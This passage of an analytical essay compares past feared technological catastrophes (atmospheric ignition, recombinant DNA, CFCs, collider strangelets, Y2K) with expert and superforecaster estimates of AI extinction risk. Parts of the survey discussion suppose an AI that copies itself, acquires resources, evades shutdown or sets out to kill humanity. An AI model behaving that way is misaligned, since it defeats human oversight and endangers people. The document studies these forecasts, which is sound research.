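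Other critics doubt that there is any bias to correct. *Against Anthropic Shadow* concludes that the simple method of estimating catastrophic risk is probably fine, and *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) also rejects the claim of bias. An example from the philosopher John Leslie helps explain why. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, because survival is far more probable if they did. In the same way, a long history is far more probable if the risk is low, even though only survivors can look back on it.

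Observer selection therefore weakens the record on natural hazards only slightly, and it matters even less for technology, where the record is too short to show much. Even if nuclear weapons had carried a 1 percent chance of extinction every year since 1945, humans would have had a 44 percent chance of surviving to 2026. Better evidence about a technology comes from events that left witnesses, such as accidents, near misses and predicted disasters that did not happen.

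## Past technologies that were expected to cause unprecedented disasters

Since the 1940s, scientists have several times asked whether a technology might cause a disaster that no technology had caused before, such as burning the atmosphere or turning the Earth into another kind of matter. Good records exist for five of these cases, showing what outcome people feared, what evidence they had about it, and what happened.

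### Setting fire to the air

Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The atmosphere is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. If fusion in each layer of air released enough energy to start fusion in the next, the whole atmosphere would burn.

By the time of the July 1945 test, the physicists were satisfied that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained why in a 1946 Los Alamos report. They compared how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy through radiation from its electrons, which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

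Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the energy that fusion would release. They assumed that nuclei react practically whenever they touch, and that each reaction releases as much energy as the most powerful of the likely ones. Even then, the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains shrank as the air got hotter, and fell below 3 at around 100 billion degrees. But a fire at that temperature could sustain itself only in a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius, and heating that much air would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, compared with the roughly six kilograms in the bomb tested in 1945.

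Konopinski, Marvin and Teller mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also warned that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

The 1946 report gave no probability of catastrophe, but one became famous. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no way to derive such a figure from the report. When Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the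 original calculations, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Compton's number also seems inconsistent with his remark, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

Calculations about new weapons can be wrong. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Deliberately overestimating the rate of a known reaction makes a safety calculation more cautious, but it gives no protection against a reaction that nobody has thought of. When Konopinski and his colleagues studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, they did look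 for other reactions, including ones with hydrogen in the steam that an explosion might raise from the oceans.

### Genes moved between species

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to work with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that the altered DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg put the work on hold. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance.

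Biologists feared they might turn harmless microbes into ones that resisted drugs, made toxins or caused cancer. In July 1974 Berg and others called for a pause in some of the research until scientists could assess the hazards, and researchers everywhere observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end the pause.

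The participants had few data. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that the new techniques had put them "in an area of biology with many unknowns" and gave this ignorance as the reason for caution. Novelty therefore affected how experiments were to be carried out, but the participants did not say that a disaster was likely. They thought many of the hazards might turn out to be smaller than they suspected, and they admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

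They planned to match the precautions to the estimated risk and revise both as knowledge improved. For the safest experiments, they recommended laboratory coats and no eating at the bench. For the most dangerous, they wanted airlocks, showers and bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. They deferred a few kinds of experiment, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They also listed questions to answer, such as whether laboratory bacteria survive in the wild and whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them.

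The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the plan into guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, it required a weakened strain of *E. coli* of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For others, researchers first had to feed the strain to animals to confirm that it was safe. The agency relaxed the rules as experience accumulated. In January 1980, for example, it lowered the physical precautions for some experiments with the K-12 strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of all studies used (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

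By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some were part of the curriculum in good high schools. Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done millions of experiments without incident and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health. Biologists had also discovered that genes move between species in nature, so the technique was less new than it had seemed.

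Berg and Maxine Singer had both helped to organise the Asilomar meeting, so they were not neutral judges of it. Still, a clean record of that length is strong evidence that ordinary experiments are safe. By the rule of three, a million harmless experiments limit the risk to about 3 in a million for each further experiment of the same kind. This limit does not apply to work with unusually dangerous microbes. In 2001 Australian researchers added an immune-system gene to mousepox virus and found that the altered virus killed mice that could resist the ordinary one.

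Berg and Singer also thought that the public debate had focused too much on the novelty of the techniques. As a result, regulators applied special criteria to genetically modified plants, whose few changes were precise and known, and looser ones to traditionally bred plants, which were likely to contain unidentified changes. The strictness of the criteria therefore depended on how new the method was rather than how dangerous the plant was.

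### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Scientists raised the alarm about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) after manufacturers had sold them for forty years. CFCs were used in refrigerators from the 1930s and later in spray cans, and manufacturers valued them because they neither burn nor poison people. Anyone who judged them by their safety record would have ranked them among the safest industrial chemicals.

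In 1974 the chemists Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, asked where the gases end up. CFCs are so unreactive that almost nothing in the lower air breaks them down. Molina and Rowland suggested that they therefore drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

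The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, no human product was known to have damaged it on a global scale, and no one had measured a loss. The evidence consisted of chemistry that people could test in a laboratory and measurements showing that CFCs were building up in the air.

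In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over one of their Antarctic stations had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Computer models of the early 1980s had predicted a global loss of only a few percent over many decades, because the modellers had left out reactions that take place on the surface of polar ice clouds. In 1987 scientists flew instruments into the ozone hole and found that chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone, rose sharply where ozone fell.

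Governments agreed in September 1987 on a protocol to control CFC emissions (Rowland, 1987, *This Week's Citation Classic*). By the time of Rowland's Nobel lecture, the concentrations of some CFCs had peaked, but he still expected large ozone losses over Antarctica every spring until the middle of the twenty-first century (Rowland, 1996, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*). Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but NASA scientists estimated in 2009 that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065.

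The ozone case is a problem both for relying on base rates alone and for treating novelty as the warning sign. Chlorofluorocarbons were a familiar technology with a clean record, yet they caused damage on an unprecedented scale. The warning came from the chemistry of chlorine, not from the technology's novelty.

### Colliders and strange matter

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at energies no laboratory had reached with such heavy nuclei. Some people feared that the collisions would produce a particle that would consume the planet. According to Kent, that would require five things to be true:

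1. A hypothetical substance called strange matter, which contains a kind of quark that ordinary nuclei lack, exists and is stable.
2. Small lumps of it, called strangelets, can be stable with a negative charge, so that they attract ordinary nuclei.
3. Collisions at RHIC could produce such lumps.
4. A lump could survive the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding matter.
5. It would then absorb nuclei and keep growing until it had eaten the Earth.

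Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. But two groups, one led by Wit Busza and the other by Arnon Dar, also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and some of these collisions resemble the ones planned at Brookhaven. If such collisions often made killer strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. Dar's group similarly argued that stars would be exploding more often than astronomers observe.

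Dar's group concluded that the chance of a rapid catastrophe in ten years of running the collider was less than 2 in 100 million. Busza's group gave three limits, depending on how cautious its assumptions were, and the loosest was about 1 in 10,000. In the first version of its paper, the group said this left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent guesses that the mistake came from how the group used the Moon. If a catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be:

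e^(−10,000), which is practically zero

So the Moon rules out a near-certain catastrophe. But the expected number of strangelets falls in step with the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon over its whole history would be one, and its chance of surviving would be:

e^(−1), or about 37 percent

The Moon's survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. Dar's group made a similar error when it wrote that its limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. At that limit, 2 in 100 million per decade, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years is one, which gives about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

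Kent also objected that a small probability of catastrophe can still mean many expected deaths. With 6 billion people alive, Dar's limit allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which did not accept a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the same limit on expected deaths would allow a risk of at most about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Dar's limit is about two million times higher. Counting future generations would make the acceptable risk lower still.

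The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He was partly right, because the figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent agreed that the true risk could well be zero, but objected that the physicists had presented their limits as enough reassurance on their own, when they were not. Busza's group withdrew its remark about a comfortable margin after Kent criticised it, and refined its calculation so that the loosest limit became about 1 in 100,000. It said that it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, but maintained that the theoretical arguments were enough. Kent noted that in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

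The arguments from theory and from the Moon's survival are also not fully independent. The limits based on the Moon depend on assumptions about how strangelets form and move, so a mistake in the theory could affect both. Errors are easy to make. Kent's own paper gave twice the correct figure for Busza's loosest limit until he corrected it in 2015.

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and ran for about a quarter of a century, and CERN began colliding lead nuclei at far higher energies in 2010. Neither destroyed the Earth. This is almost no evidence about who was right in the dispute over the limits on the risk, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

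### The year 2000 problem

Many programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so computers might read the year 2000 as 1900. The practice was decades old, but so much had never depended on it before. By the late 1990s, banks, power stations, airlines and armies all ran on linked computers. Some people predicted that these computers would fail together at midnight on 31 December 1999, and the gloomiest predicted long power cuts, food shortages and accidental missile launches.

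Engineers could test individual programs for the year 2000 bug by setting a computer's clock forward to 1 January 2000, and many programs failed. But nobody could run that test on the world economy, so nobody knew whether thousands of small faults would add up to a collapse. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs.

The year 2000 computer bug did not cause the predicted collapse. Some alarms and monitoring equipment failed at Japanese nuclear plants, and the United States lost data from some of its spy satellites for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

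The quiet New Year is weak evidence about how serious the danger had been. Suppose a quiet New Year had a 90 percent chance if the danger was great and the repairs were good, and a 99 percent chance if the danger was always slight. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.1 in favour of slight danger, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

Countries that did little to prepare for the year 2000 computer bug are better evidence of how dangerous it was. If an unprepared country had a 20 percent chance of a quiet New Year under great danger and a 99 percent chance under slight danger, a quiet New Year would be about 5 times as likely under slight danger. Critics of the spending pointed out that Italy and South Korea had made less effort than the United States and had few problems. Defenders replied that these countries relied less on computers or bought software that someone else had already repaired.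 If so, they were not really unprepared, and the ratio should be well below 5. The repairs probably prevented a great many faults, and people who expected a general collapse were probably wrong, though the evidence for the second conclusion is weaker.

### What decided each case

| Technology | What was new | Predicted disaster | Evidence about that disaster | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
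| Atomic bomb | Extreme heat in the open air | The whole atmosphere burns | Calculation of energy gains and losses | The air did not ignite |
| Recombinant DNA | Joining genes from different species in a laboratory | Laboratory microbes cause disease or cancer | Very little in 1975, then tests and years of experience | No documented harm to public health by 1995 |
| CFCs | Little, after forty years of use | Damage to the ozone layer | Chemistry in 1974, Antarctic measurements from 1985 | Severe Antarctic losses, and controls that limited the damage |
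| Heavy-ion collider | Collision energies new to laboratories | Strange matter consumes the Earth | Theory, the survival of the Moon and the rate of exploding stars | No disaster |
| Two-digit dates | Dependence on linked computers | Essential services fail together | Tests of single programs, but none of the whole | Scattered faults after large-scale repairs |

Calculating or measuring the predicted outcome settled the questions about the atomic bomb and the ozone layer. Theory settled the collider question for most physicists, though the limits they cited were weaker than they claimed. Tests and experience settled the question about recombinant DNA, at least for ordinary experiments. Testing showed that many individual programs would fail in the year 2000, but the question of a general collapse was never clearly settled.

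Novelty gave people a reason to investigate whether the bomb and the collider would cause a disaster, and at Asilomar it was a reason for caution while they investigated. But it didn't settle any of these questions. When people found an answer, it came from more specific facts, such as the rate at which hot air loses energy or how well bacteria survive outside a laboratory.

Evidence about the outcome counted against danger in the case of the bomb and for danger in the case of CFCs, so asking for it did not favour the optimists. It also did not mean waiting for people to be harmed. Molina and Rowland had a good argument eleven years before anyone reported the Antarctic losses. It was good because chemists could check each step. Sceptics about AI could accept an argument of the same kind if other people could test its parts.

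One weakness of the comparison with AI is that physicists in 1945 and chemists in 1974 had mature theories to calculate with, and cosmic rays had already caused collisions on the Moon similar to those in a collider. Biologists in 1975 had neither a mature theory nor a natural precedent, and they had to work in stages, starting with weakened organisms and relaxing the rules as results came in. People who think there is no theory of what a superintelligence would do are in a position more like the biologists', though they may not get the chance to correct an early mistake.

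The five cases are famous ones, not a random sample, so one fulfilled prediction in five does not establish a base rate of 20 percent. People remember warnings that were spectacularly right or wrong and forget the rest. Action reduced the harm from CFCs and probably from two-digit dates, so the count of disasters understates what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warnings. The list also could not include a fulfilled prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

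### Counting false alarms

A larger collection of warnings avoids some of these problems. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) investigated how often regulators had acted against dangers that did not exist. They found 88 alleged examples by interviewing experts and searching the literature, much of it by critics of regulation.

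They then checked each one. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions: regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, and on journal articles if there was nothing else. Only four of the 88 cases qualified. A later account, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists all of them, and they divide as follows:

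| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, damage to the ozone layer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
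| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu in 1976, a maize disease in 1971 |

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against precaution. Critics of regulation had compiled a poor list, since almost a third of the cases they called false alarms were real risks. But the study doesn't show that false alarms are rare, because it started with warnings that had been called overreactions, not with a sample of all warnings.

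The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the case does not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Adding all 11 cases in which nobody acted would raise the total to 15, although at least one of those 11, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, did injure women. Proving that something is harmless is also very hard. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Under such a strict standard, many false alarms will stay in the uncertain group indefinitely.

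Cox (2007), by contrast, argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that Hansen and colleagues had classed some of the 28 risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value, or a statistical association as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could do so.

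The bigger problem for the question of extinction is that most of the 88 warnings concerned ordinary harms, such as cancer from a food additive, rather than unprecedented ones. The main exceptions are ozone depletion and global warming, and the study classes both as real risks. It does not include the atomic bomb, particle colliders or the year 2000 problem.

In one of the four false alarms, officials went wrong by relying on the historical record. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the flu of 1918, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Officials also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and according to one theory, epidemics came every eleven years and the next was due in 1977. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country.

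About 40 million Americans had received the 1976 swine flu vaccine when health officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths. Researchers in England had meanwhile given the virus to six volunteers, only four of whom developed even minor symptoms, and had concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. The trial was tiny, but it provided evidence about the virus itself, which the historical record did not, and the expected epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still hesitate to call President Ford's decision to vaccinate the country wrong, because the virus might have killed millions if it had returned.

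## How forecasters who accept the first claim divide on the second

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict the future, has asked several groups of forecasters what AI will be able to do this century and whether it will end humanity. The forecasters mostly agree that very powerful AI is coming, but their probabilities of extinction differ eightfold or, in one study, more than a hundredfold.

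### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate. The others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The participants answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100.

The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 percent and about 2 percent.

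The two groups were much closer on the technology. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters put the chance of that by 2100 at 75 percent, and the AI experts, only five of whom answered, put it at 87 percent. If extinction by AI requires AGI, dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for AGI gives the risk once AGI exists, which is about 3.4 percent for the experts and 0.5 percent for the superforecasters. This calculation is crude, but it narrows the gap only from eightfold to about sevenfold, so nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives.

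Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion moved neither side much, even though the organisers gave participants incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. The same bias could affect superforecasters, whose forecast of 0.38 percent for 2100 also cannot be checked soon.

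### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Some readers of the tournament's results, including Alexander, thought the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The organisers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction by AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The other eleven participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is wider than it would be between two typical forecasters.

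The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks each of them had a call with an opponent and had to summarise the opponent's view. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments well. They still disagreed:

| Question | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
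| The world economy grows by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if annual world output stayed below $1 trillion, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive under its rule would not count, and one concerned participant lowered their estimate for roughly that reason.

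The sceptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group that AI would surpass people at most mental work, yet their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe was about 170 times lower. This is the clearest recorded case of people accepting a strong form of the technology claim while rejecting the outcome claim.

The two groups agree less about the technology than the 90 percent figure suggests. The sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks to keep needing people, as happened with self-driving cars, and expected robots to lag behind software. They gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or because people decided against it. The concerned group gave this a 4 percent chance. Both groups expected unprecedented technology, but many sceptics pictured something like the internet, while many concerned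 participants pictured a successor to humanity.

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, and is one of the few forecasters on record to have changed their estimate because of a base rate.

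### Base rates on both sides

A concerned participant, Wesley (all names are aliases), said that sticking close to reference classes was less appropriate for AI than for most forecasts, and argued from the details instead. Another, Pascal, wrote that base rates are not very helpful if AGI is transformative enough to make the economy grow 15 percent a year. That argument is reasonable, but the sceptics thought such growth had a 2 percent chance, so for them Pascal's reason for dropping base rates hardly applied.

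The concerned group still used base rates, but usually started from a different reference class, the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. Wesley also argued, more modestly, that when reference classes point to different priors, people should at least doubt extremely confident starting points. This is a strong objection to Claire, a sceptic who began the project at 0.0000001 percent. It is a weak objection to a sceptic at 1 percent, and it doesn't support an estimate of 20 percent.

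The sceptics' own base rates were mostly general. They held that technology spreads more slowly than its makers expect, that long chains of events rarely happen in full, and that theories about the future usually turn out wrong. One sceptic, Blake, compared fears about AI to fears about the year 2000 bug. One of the concerned participants noticed that the two groups also differed on whether survival or catastrophe is the default.

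In a survey on the possible causes of extinction by 2100, the two groups differed most on whether an AI would bring it about on purpose. The median forecast was 12 percent among the concerned and 0.02 percent among the sceptics, a 600-fold gap. For extinction that an AI causes by accident, the medians were 3 percent and 0.01 percent. For extinction through human misuse of AI, they were 0.5 percent and 0.03 percent, a 17-fold gap. The sceptics could imagine people doing terrible things with AI but doubted that an AI would set out to kill everyone.

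Their arguments on this point had little to do with novelty. Blake remarked that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but don't try to eradicate every cockroach on Earth. Others argued that violence has serious drawbacks and that systems trained on human writing would probably pick up human values. Gus, a sceptic, put the chance that a superintelligence would seek extinction at 15 percent, and guessed that other sceptics would find that high. The concerned participants replied that an AI could pursue almost any goal better with the resources people use and without people trying to stop it. Riley, one of the concerned participants, thought a system willing to kill 60 percent of humanity would probably not care enough to spare the rest.

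*Why They Disagree*, a study published in December 2025, found a similar pattern in arguments from the Lex Fridman Podcast. When speakers disagreed about jobs, they mostly disagreed about whether theories drawn from the past apply to AI. When they disagreed about extinction, they argued more about whether engineers can design a complex system to behave as intended, or whether its behaviour emerges in ways nobody planned. Podcast guests are not a sample of forecasters, and people in the 2023 project did argue about the past when they discussed extinction. But both studies suggest that much of the disagreement about extinction would remain even if the argument about precedent were settled.

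### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to forecast dozens of events that could happen by 2030, and to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe if each event happened. Before taking any event into account, the two groups' median estimates of that probability were about 25 percent and 0.1 percent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
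|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
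| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

The sceptics wanted demonstrations. If METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that a system could copy itself and evade shutdown, the sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold. The concerned group would revise their estimates most in response to news about alignment, including theoretical findings that would not change the sceptics' estimates.

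Even a tenfold rise only takes the sceptics to 1 percent, and arithmetic limits how often they can expect one. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If p is the chance that new evidence takes a sceptic from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, then:

p × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so p ≤ 10%

Someone who thought a tenfold rise more likely than that should already have a higher estimate.

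For the same reason, news by 2030 was unlikely to bring the groups together. Knowing the answer to the METR question would help most, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that it would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that change would come from worried forecasters becoming slightly less worried if the testers found nothing.

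Each group put more trust in its own kind of expert. Of the possible events by 2030, the sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction by AI at 5 percent or more. The concerned group would learn most from a change of mind among alignment researchers, which would not change the median sceptic's estimate at all.

These conditional figures are shaky. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about deadly AI events, their median estimate of the risk if such events occurred was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on a version of it, the median was 17 percent, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. Some probably saw the deaths as proof of danger, and others as a warning that governments would act on.

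They were similarly divided over growth. Ten of the 22 participants said that a year of 15 percent growth would make them think existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some argued that people could get such growth only from AI they had learned to control. So even strong evidence for the technology claim would raise some participants' estimates of catastrophe and lower others'.

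### The next thousand years

The groups came closest to agreement when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of harms caused by AI over a much longer period. These included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median estimate for the next thousand years was 40 percent, and the sceptics' was 30 percent.

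They spread the risk over time very differently. The concerned group put 35 percent before 2100, 3 percent in the following century and 1 percent in the eight centuries after that. The sceptics put 7.6 percent before 2100, 12 percent in the following century and 20 percent later. (These are medians of separate answers, so they need not add up to the totals.)

Both totals include futures in which humanity is miserable but numerous, so it would be a stretch to call this agreement about extinction. Still, the wider estimates change how to interpret the sceptics' 0.12 percent. Their estimate for the wider set of harms before 2100 was more than sixty times as high, and several described their own figures as worrying. Gus said that for the sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". The objection that 2100 is too soon came up repeatedly. James, a sceptic, said his view of the risk would be substantially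 different for the twenty-second century or later.

### How well they predicted AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. Four questions concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent chance to what happened, and the experts 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Their median forecasts for when AI would reach that level had been 2035 and 2030, respectively.

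Expecting little change worked fairly well except on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur. Both groups also overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not too cautious about technology in general.

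Forecasters continued to underestimate AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one that year. In September, according to Live Science, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

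Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd also notes that most forecasters, though they underestimated what AI could do, rightly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

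### Estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures from human forecasters come from the same panel of experts, which it surveyed in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' estimates for a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years because of AI, which is far short of extinction. The estimates cover two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

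In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which reports the median answer of four leading AI models to a similar question. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the models' first forecasts with the estimates the experts gave without a scenario.

| Who estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
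|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 5 percent is lower than the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022 for a similar event, even though AI progressed faster over those four years than almost anyone predicted. The institute recruited different people, so the drop does not show that experts have become less worried. Superforecasters are not always less worried than experts. The median superforecaster on the panel gave a 70 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62 percent.

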